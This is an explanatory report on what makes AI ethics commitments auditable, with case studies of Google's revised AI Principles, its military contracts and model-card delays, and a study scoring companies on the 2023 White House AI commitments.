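# Auditable Assurance for AI Ethics Commitments: Evaluation Frequency, Documentation and Risk Thresholds

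## What makes an AI ethics commitment auditable

An AI ethics commitment is a public promise by a named organisation, usually a company or a government, about how it will build or use artificial intelligence. These promises address harms ranging from everyday ones, such as discrimination, to disasters, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. A commitment is auditable when a person who had no part in making it can gather evidence and judge whether the organisation kept it, and when different auditors would reach the same verdict.

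Many published statements about AI are too loose to audit. A principle states a value or an aim without specifying what evidence would show that anyone had honoured it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) states, for example, that AI systems should not "discriminate unfairly against individuals". Nobody could audit a system against those words alone, because they do not define which differences in treatment are unfair. A commitment is a promise by a particular organisation, such as a company's announcement that it will test its software for discrimination. A legal requirement binds the organisation whether or not it promised anything, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach. An audit criterion is a condition precise enough that two competent checkers with the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

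Legal force and precision are separate properties. A statute that requires "appropriate" safeguards is binding, but two auditors may still disagree about whether an organization has complied. A company can also voluntarily adopt a numerical limit that anyone could check, even though it is not legally enforceable.

### Shared principles, disputed meanings

Most early AI ethics statements were lists of principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI and found that 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Five themes each appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), avoidance of harm, or "non-maleficence" (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84. Fjeld and colleagues (2020) sorted 36 prominent documents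 into eight themes that overlap heavily with these five.

The counts overstate how much the documents agreed. Under transparency alone, Jobin and colleagues found that some documents called for companies to disclose source code, while others called for disclosure of how a system uses data, its limitations, or investments in AI. They also found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations made most of the proposals for audits, while private companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

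Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave reasons to expect little from lists of AI ethics principles. The lists resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have shaped medical practice, but Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks four things medicine has. First, doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient, whereas AI companies owe theirs mainly to shareholders. Second, medicine has a long professional history in which scandals produced specific rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. Third, it has tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics review committees. Fourth, its legal and professional bodies can punish people who break the rules.

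Fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people sincerely and rationally hold conflicting versions of it. Whoever turns the word into a measurable requirement has to choose a version, and Mittelstadt points out that the consensus behind the principle does not carry over to that choice. Each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification. So an auditor can truthfully report that a company met its criterion for fairness, and people who reject the criterion will have no reason to feel reassured. Mittelstadt accepts that the principled approach would have succeeded if AI ethics led to regulation with clear duties towards users and the people whose data the systems process.

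### Six questions and a worked example

Six questions, put to any commitment, show how far an outsider could check it:

1. What exactly does it cover?
2. What condition must hold?
3. How often does someone test that condition?
4. What record must exist afterwards?
5. Who checks, and with what access?
6. What follows from failure?

Suppose a company that sells speech-to-text software publishes the sentence "We regularly test our models for bias." (The company and its numbers are invented.)

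A promise about "our models" could cover one model or forty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, describes two mistakes that can result from this vagueness. An auditor may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier version that the company built for a single customer. Or the company may keep the same model but change the filters, instructions and tools around it, so that the finding no longer describes what people use. A tighter promise would cover every transcription model the company sells, in the configuration that customers receive.

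The condition takes the most work to define. An obvious measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, which is the number of words the software substitutes, deletes or inserts divided by the number of words the speaker said. The company could calculate it separately for speakers with each of eight listed accents. Suppose the best-served group has an error rate of 6% and the worst-served 10%. The model fails if no group's rate may be more than three percentage points above the best group's, but passes if no group's rate may be more than twice the best group's, since 10 divided by 6 is about 1.7. Both rules are reasonable readings of "no bias", which is an example of the problem Mittelstadt describes. The three-point rule also has a loophole, because the company could let the best group's error rate rise to 8% and pass without helping anybody. A 9% ceiling on every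 group's error rate would prevent this.

In its guidance on bias audits, the UK government asks, "Is some bias acceptable?" Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey of assessment methods for the Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range before the test. Otherwise, the company can look at the results and then pick a rule its model passes. The rule should also specify the sample size, because chance could decide the outcome of a test with only ten speakers per accent.

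A commitment to test an AI system "regularly" sets no maximum time between tests, so a company that tested once every ten years could claim to have kept it. If the company instead commits to testing "before each release, and at least every six months", an auditor can work out when each test was due and whether a missing test is a breach.

The record should identify the version tested, the recordings used and each group's error rate, and it should include runs with poor results. Otherwise, the company can test ten times and file only the best result. A company that holds the test recordings can train on them, so an outside auditor with no stake in the result should hold them and run the test.

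The last question differs from the others, since an outsider can check a promise that carries no penalty. But a failed test then costs the company only embarrassment, and only if somebody publishes the result. With all six answers in place, the seven-word promise reads:

> An outside auditor will test every transcription model we sell, as customers receive it, before each release and at least every six months. Each test will use recordings we have not seen, from at least 200 speakers of each of eight listed accents. No accent's word error rate may exceed 9%, or exceed the lowest accent's rate by more than three percentage points. We will publish the results of every test within 30 days, keep them for five years, and not sell any version that fails.

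The rewritten text covers accents but leaves out children's voices, stammers and anything else nobody thought to list. Bogen warns against sacrificing broader inquiry for specificity. A company that wanted to find unknown problems would still need open-ended testing that no criterion can describe beforehand.

### What accountants mean by assurance

The vocabulary for checking other people's claims comes largely from accountancy. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is a standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, such as a company's sustainability report. Assurance here means a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence in a claim. It requires at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, the practitioner gathers evidence and writes the conclusion, and the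 intended users rely on it. In the transcription example, these are the company, the outside auditor, and the customers.

Assurance in the accountants' sense requires an independent party, so a company that tests itself and publishes the result has not provided it, even if it tested well. The UK government uses the term more loosely to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, which an in-house team can do.

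Before taking on a job, the practitioner must establish that suitable criteria exist. The IAASB lists five features of such criteria:

- Relevance: they produce information that helps the users decide something.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they produce information free from bias.
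- Understandability: the users can follow what comes out.

ICAEW, the body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, words reliability slightly differently, asking for consistency between "similarly qualified" practitioners. This restriction suits AI because a layperson and a machine-learning engineer may well interpret the same test log differently.

Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria under the IAASB standard, so most AI ethics principles from the late 2010s do not qualify. A less thorough examination does not solve the problem, because it requires suitable criteria too. However, the practitioner can report on only the part of a subject for which suitable criteria exist. This is likely to be the realistic option for many ethics commitments, provided the report states clearly that the rest was not examined.

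More than one set of criteria can be suitable. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, with different results. Users therefore need to see which criteria the practitioner applied. In its guidance, the UK government argues for agreed technical standards on similar grounds: "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

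Accountants also distinguish two strengths of conclusion. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states a positive opinion, for instance that the error rates comply with the criterion in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, and may examine fewer items or rely more on asking staff and less on testing the company's controls. The practitioner then concludes only that, based on this work, nothing has come to their attention that suggests non-compliance. The report must tell readers that this assurance is substantially lower. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, since practitioners test samples and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive.

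### Evaluation, verification and audit

Bogen observes that people often use auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its faults) and assurance interchangeably, so stakeholders expect different things from the same exercise. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the main terms. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation running it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which provides assurance that claims are accurate or that an organisation meets a standard.

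Measuring the transcription model's error rate is an evaluation, while confirming that the company's published figure of 6% matches the test logs is verification. An auditor of the full promise would use both, and would also check whether the company tested every version on sale and what it did with the ones that failed. So a developer can publish many pages of evaluation results that no outsider has audited.

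An audit that only verifies a company's claims can be no more demanding than the claims themselves. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm this and the public would learn almost nothing. The researchers therefore want auditors to assess developers against laws, standards and good industry practice as well as the developers' own statements. They concede that in January 2026 no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria existed for the most capable AI systems. Until such criteria exist, how much an audit can show depends largely on how precisely a company words its promises.

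### The four AI Assurance Levels

The value of an audit conclusion depends on what the auditor saw and what they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A higher level means more confidence in the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are very poor.

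| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness as judged in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states about itself | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the sampled areas represent the rest, and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
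| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has an unknown method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor queries several versions of one system through its API, the interface by which outside software uses a model. The auditor can switch off certain safety filters, read a limited set of internal documents and interview a few key staff. This is enough to catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between policies and documentation, but not deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks, which has the same negative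 form as the accountants' limited assurance.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because most outside assessments at the time used only public information and public products, and only some very recent ones had reached AAL-1. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, although work this limited would not qualify as an audit under the standards of certain other fields.

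AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At this level, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations, reads records of decisions, interviews staff about how those decisions are made in practice, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers get. The auditor can then reach a positive conclusion, for example that the company followed its own release procedure. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

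More hours of the same work would not produce an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, such as an undisclosed training run or a second copy of a model without its safeguards. A company can easily show the systems it has, but to show that there are no others, it needs a trustworthy account of how all its computing hardware has been used.

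Methods for producing such an account include cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, logs that reveal tampering, and chips that sign evidence about their own configuration. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither level was yet technically or organisationally feasible. In one related trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to run an evaluation without either revealing its secrets to the other, but the trial had covered only small systems outside production. AAL-3 also faces institutional obstacles, because an auditor would need authority to examine any process for years and funding from someone other than the audited company.

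The dates for the upper levels assume that significant investment starts soon, so they are closer to targets than predictions. Several authors work at organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know first-hand what access developers grant, and they also have some stake in there being more audits.

### Schedules and thresholds

Tests can run on a fixed schedule, in response to events, or continuously. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing a test's timing on how quickly its subject changes. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. Training runs, releases and serious incidents call for a review when they happen. A model's live behaviour and configuration can change within days, so they propose software that monitors both continuously and raises an alert when either departs from the approved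 state.

Fixed dates alone are poorly suited to a product that changes often, because an annual audit of a model that its developer updates monthly is out of date for most of the year. A schedule based on events depends on what counts as an event. If the company decides which updates are big enough to count, it also controls whether a review happens, and nobody has yet settled how large a change in capability should trigger one. A well-drafted commitment therefore sets an evaluation interval, which is the longest time or the largest change in the system allowed between two evaluations. It may also set an expiry date for the finding.

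Thresholds turn a test result into a decision, and two kinds are common in AI safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stricter safeguards, such as the ability to give a beginner substantial help in making a known biological weapon. The company breaches its commitment only if a model reaches that level and the company does not add the safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability or severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept, and exceeding it is itself a failure. An example is a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people.

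The same model can be over a capability threshold but under a risk threshold, or the reverse. A very capable model that only a few vetted customers can use, behind strong safeguards, might be past the capability threshold but well within the risk threshold. A somewhat weaker model that anyone can download and modify could exceed the risk threshold without reaching the capability threshold.

Capability thresholds are easier to audit than risk thresholds, although the public cares about the harm. With enough access, an auditor can rerun a capability test and compare the scores. An estimate of risk combines the test result with assumptions about who would misuse the model, how often the safeguards would fail and how much damage would follow, so the auditor has to judge an argument as well as a measurement. The 9% ceiling in the transcription example limits harm directly and is still easy to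 check, but only because an auditor can count badly transcribed sentences.

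## Google's AI Principles and what journalists could check

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, days after confirming that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Google's staff had protested against the contract. The company called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They consisted of seven objectives and a list of four kinds of AI that Google would not build. In February 2025, Google replaced them with a shorter text that has no such list.

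### The two versions compared

Google's current text, *Our AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Most of the 2018 objectives have a counterpart under one of these headings.

| 2018 clause | Counterpart since February 2025 | Could an outsider test the 2018 clause? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be socially beneficial: proceed where "we believe" benefits substantially exceed risks | Develop AI where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks | No, Google does the weighing |
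| Avoid unfair bias, particularly over race, gender and other listed traits | "Avoid unfair bias", without the list of traits | Only after someone defines "unfair" |
| Build and test for safety, with some tests only "in appropriate cases" | Rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards | No |
| Be accountable: feedback, explanations, appeal, human control | Human oversight and feedback, with no mention of explanations or appeal | Partly, by looking for an appeal route in a product |
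| Privacy: notice, consent, control over data | "Promoting privacy and security" | Partly, by looking for a consent screen |
| Scientific excellence | Scientific method and open inquiry | No |
| Limit harmful uses, weighing four factors such as scale | None | No |
| Will not build: technologies that cause overall harm | None, beyond the weighing of benefits and risks | No |
| Will not build: weapons | None | Yes, in clear cases |
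| Will not build: surveillance that violates international norms | None | Only after someone picks the norms |
| Will not build: technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight should "align with" the same principles | Only where the law is settled |

Most of the list of exclusions has the same weakness as the objectives, although it looks much stricter. The first item ruled out technologies that cause overall harm, then allowed a "material risk of harm" wherever Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it. To prove a breach, an outsider would have needed evidence of what Google believed.

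The weapons item covered weapons and anything else whose main purpose or "implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury. Here, anyone who found a Google contract to build a missile guidance system could have called it a breach without knowing anything about Google's beliefs. A military contract alone would not have shown a breach, because Google said in the same post that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

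Maven shows that borderline cases are hard to judge. According to The Intercept (2019), the project was meant to help identify drone targets faster, while Google later claimed that its own part was not intended for lethal purposes. Software that labels objects in video is not itself a weapon, and it is debatable whether it "directly" facilitates injury.

Even the weapons item left most of the previous section's six questions unanswered, since it had no schedule, required record, outside checker or penalty. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did not specify how the company would be held to the principles. Google also kept the right to change the principles. The copy of the list in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) ends, "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

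The revision removed one fairly good test and several poor ones. If a reporter found a Google weapons contract today, the contract would not breach any published principle, provided Google judged the benefits to be large enough.

### Google's reasons and the critics' reply

Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for it. They also described a global competition for AI leadership, and argued that democracies should lead and work with like-minded companies on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

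The post did not mention that the list was gone. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the post, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance*. Senator Markey's office complained about this omission in a letter to the company and called the new commitment to "pursue AI responsibly" vague. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the civil-liberties group EPIC described the change as breaking a promise.

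Google has a point that the 2018 wording fits general-purpose technology badly, since a chatbot model has no principal purpose. But that is a reason to rewrite the clause, and the blog post contains the start of a replacement. In it, Google says it will consider whether a job needs "bespoke research and development" or uses widely available technology. A rule against bespoke work on weapons would be fairly easy to check, but Google offers the distinction only as something to "take into account".

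Outsiders could document the deletion because other people had kept copies. Weatherbed, writing for The Verge, linked to the Internet Archive's saved copy of the old section. Werdmuller (2025), in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*, quotes TechCrunch's report that the section was still on the page a week earlier. Archived copies prove what a company published and narrow down when it changed the text, but they can't show why it made the change or whether the change affected any project.

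### What the annual reports disclose

Google has reported every year since 2019 on how it applies its principles. In the 2023 report, Google says it carried out more than 500 AI Principles reviews that year, more than double the previous number. It reviewed all generative AI projects and paid particular attention to areas including government work, surveillance and biometrics. For software that generates realistic pictures of people, reviewers weighed the risk of deepfakes against the benefits to small businesses and creators, and agreed to make the technology available with strict testing and filters.

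Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes how executives examine test results and remaining risks before deciding on a launch. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. It also mentions more than 350 exercises in which an internal team attacked Google's products to find faults.

These figures measure activity, and a committee that approved everything could also report 500 reviews. To judge whether the reviews restrain the company, a reader would need to know how many launches they stopped or delayed, which the 2026 report does not include.

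A leak revealed one apparent refusal. According to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Its submission was successful, but it withdrew in February 2026. Bloomberg saw records that referred to an internal ethics review before the withdrawal.

The records are decent evidence that a review took place, but they don't establish that it caused the withdrawal, and leaked papers show only what the leaker chose to pass on. If the review did cause it, Google was still refusing some weapons work a year after deleting its rule against such work. That might reassure people, but nobody outside Google could have predicted the decision from the published principles, or could use them to object if Google decided the next case differently.

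### Military contracts since the revision

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The details emerged more than a year later in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site had sued for government records under the US Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Google also agreed to brief officials on US adversaries' AI techniques and lead seminars on responsible AI.

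A contract is much better evidence than a press release because it records what each side has agreed to do. But the government had blacked out many of the pages, including the descriptions of work that it added later, and the set was incomplete. An amendment to OpenAI's contract contains a fully redacted section headed "System Oversight". None of the papers about Google has such a section, but the Pentagon had not yet handed over Google's contract for classified networks, where one would expect to find it. Its absence therefore doesn't show that Google's deal lacks oversight. Google did not answer The Intercept's questions.

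Reporters also must check that they have the final version. The released papers included a Pentagon request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom decline an instruction. OpenAI said that this was an early draft and that the signed agreement omitted the request, as The Intercept (2026) reported in a separate article. The site had asked only for signed contracts, and nothing on the papers identified them as drafts.

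Google's classified deal dates from 27 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company confirmed to the press that it had amended its Pentagon contract, but the terms come from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information. According to The Decoder's account of those terms, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google will adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Hundreds of employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse.

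In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Critics said the contract language behind this commitment is not legally binding. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, posted that Google "can't veto usage".

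This deal probably would not have broken the 2018 principles on its face, because a general-purpose model is not designed as a weapon. But the old clause also covered "implementation", so evidence that the military used Google's model to select targets would have raised the question of a breach. That evidence would have been extremely hard to get from a classified network, so deleting the clause made less practical difference here than it would have for an unclassified contract to build a particular weapon.

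The principles do not seem to have changed again in 2026. In October, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and policies, still recorded the 2025 wording of the innovation clause. Turner reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". As far as the saved copies show, that is true since February 2025 but false since 2018.

Like Turner, researcher Sofia Liguori left over military work. She resigned in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries, and Biddle (2026) interviewed her for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Former employees can describe first-hand what managers told them, but they usually can't say what a customer does with the model on its own network.

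### Model cards and the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Some promises are easier to check because they are tied to a public event. The main example is the promise to publish safety documentation when a company releases a model.

The usual document is a model card, which Google researchers proposed in a 2019 paper to help people decide when and how to use a model. Google reprints the original template in its February 2025 report. A card was to state who built the model, which version it covers, and what the model is and is not for. It was also to describe the training and test data and report performance separately for relevant groups, such as demographic groups, and for combinations of them. Google compares its modern cards to nutrition labels and says in the 2025 report that it publishes them for its "most capable models".

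The next month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a card. The magazine Fortune asked why. On 2 April a spokesperson replied that the model had been through "pre-release testing" and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later it still had not appeared, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set the gap against three public pledges:

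- In July 2023, at the White House, Google promised reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations and limitations.
- In October 2023 it committed to a G7 code of conduct under which companies publicly report their systems' capabilities and limitations.
- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it promised public transparency about its risk assessments and about how outsiders, including governments, take part in them. The pledge made an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details to a disproportionate degree.

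Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the model's release. In it, Google said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was "generally available", and that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the document "meager", while Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

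On an ordinary reading of "public release", Google's model card was three weeks late, because members of the public were already using the model and Google was advertising its benchmark scores. Google's defence depended on what counts as a release. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explains that the company publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the "experimental" stage. By that standard the card was not late, because the model available in March and April was still a trial version. However, the passages that Fortune quotes from the pledges contain no deadline and no exemption for trial versions.

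Other developers have relied on similar labels. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model".

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name every outside tester and give the exact testing dates. These changes would have turned a loose pledge into something close to an audit criterion. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

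### What the dates and the silence proved

Fortune mainly compared the date of a release with the date on a document, which anyone can do without special access. This is good evidence that a company published late, but poor evidence about whether it tested the model. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, correctly argued that without a card outsiders had "no idea" whether Google had done any safety evaluations. Google said it had tested the model before release, and nothing in the dates contradicts this, so the missing card showed only a failure to report.

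The reporters also asked Google whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had examined the model. The company's statement did not address the question. Nolan and Kahn pointed out that this silence might violate the Seoul pledge to explain how governments are involved.

In its August statement, Google said that its models undergo checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception", so it would have been wrong to read its earlier silence as a no. A reported non-answer shows only that someone asked the question and that the company chose not to answer it then. Google's eventual answer was incomplete because it gave no dates, so readers still couldn't tell whether the institute had tested the model before the public got access to it in March.

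### How Google documents its models now

Google's documentation has improved since then. Google says it published a report with the launch of Gemini 3 in late 2025, explaining how it tested the model against its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and why it considered the model safe to deploy. It also named several outside testers, including the UK institute and Apollo Research.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's public index, *Model cards*, covered dozens of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card was dated 13 October 2026.

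The index gives the date on which Google last updated each card, so it is of limited use for checking whether a card was published on time. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, but the first card appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the model's release. Copies of that version survive on other websites. To check a newer model, a reporter would have to save the page on the day of release.

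The exemption for experimental models also remains. The index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". California and New York have passed laws with reporting duties for large developers, so whether a developer can still decide for itself which models count as experimental is now partly a legal question.

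## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a model card, Fortune quoted a promise Google had made at the White House in 2023, one of eight commitments that leading AI companies accepted that year. In September 2026, six companies signed a second White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which deals mainly with internal controls and outside audits. Neither document is legally binding. Researchers have scored every company that signed the first, and their difficulties in doing so are a good guide to what the second lacks.

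### Eight commitments, thirty indicators

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

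The three-page pledge did not specify how much a company had to do to meet any of its commitments. In one sentence, the companies committed "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. An assessor would have to decide what that sentence requires before judging whether a company had complied.

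In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt from the pledge, and wrote a criterion for each one. For instance, a company could earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team only if it publicly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

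| Commitment | Number of indicators | Example of an indicator | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | 3 | Outside experts attack the model to find faults | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | The company gives the government non-public safety information | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | A programme exists to detect insider threats | 17% or 23% (see below) |
| Reporting by third parties | 2 | The company's bug bounties cover its AI systems | 34% |
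| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | AI-generated images carry a mark of their origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | The company publishes its safety evaluations | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | The company takes steps to protect children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | The company helps citizens understand AI | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who report flaws.

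The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole group then discussed the disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. An audit criterion should lead competent checkers to the same verdict, yet these scorers had worked on the criteria together and still disagreed on almost a quarter of the items. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous wording in the pledge and uneven detail in the companies' documents. They were still refining the criteria as they scored, so a second team using the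 finished version would probably agree more often.

### The scores

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The mean score was 53%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signatories scored 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that signing changed anything.

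All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The security of model weights had the lowest average score, but the paper gives two figures for it. The abstract reports 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero, while the results section reports 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is among the 11 zeros in the text but has full marks in the detailed table of scores. The average is 16.7% if Palantir scored zero and 22.9% if it scored full marks, and weight security ranks last in both cases. Readers can trace the discrepancy only because the researchers released every individual score, whereas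 most of the companies released less detail to support their own claims.

Watermarking had the highest average partly because companies whose models don't generate audio or images received the points by default. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Among the eight companies whose models do generate audio or images, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

The overall score also depends on how finely the researchers divided each commitment. Public reporting has seven indicators and reporting by third parties has two, so public reporting counts more than three times as much. If each commitment counts equally, the average falls from 53% to 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

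### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they could not find a company document that was good enough, so a zero could mean a vague document, a missing document or a missing practice. It does not show that the company broke its promise. Adobe, for example, tests its image generator, Firefly, by attacking it internally, but it scored zero for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered.

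Some of the zero scores may be mistakes. The researchers gave Amazon a zero for external red-teaming, noting that they found no relevant evidence. Yet under another indicator, they noted that Amazon reports using external red-teaming but does not publish the results.

A point is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic earned one for detecting insider threats because its published policy indicated that it had a programme, but nobody tested whether the programme worked. The researchers credited any constructive step, even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

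They also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This was fair in that each company could improve its score by publishing more. But it also means the scores measure disclosure, so a company with good paperwork would score well despite poor practice. A study of public documents does not meet even AAL-1, the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels.

The significance of a zero score depends on what the company promised. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, so a missing document comes much closer to a breach of that commitment than of the others. A company might have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights, but total silence isn't necessary, since at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators.

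The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A signatory whose new model was less powerful than GPT-4 could therefore argue that it did not have to publish a report. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which closed much of this gap.

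Other scorecards are based on the researchers' own questions instead of the companies' promises. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired the scoring method of Wang and colleagues, has 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and its distribution and use. A low score on the index is evidence of secrecy, but the company may never have promised to disclose the missing facts. The index is annual, so readers can follow a company's progress. The White House scores cover only the end of 2024 and do not show how the same companies rank today.

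### Three recommendations for the next pledge

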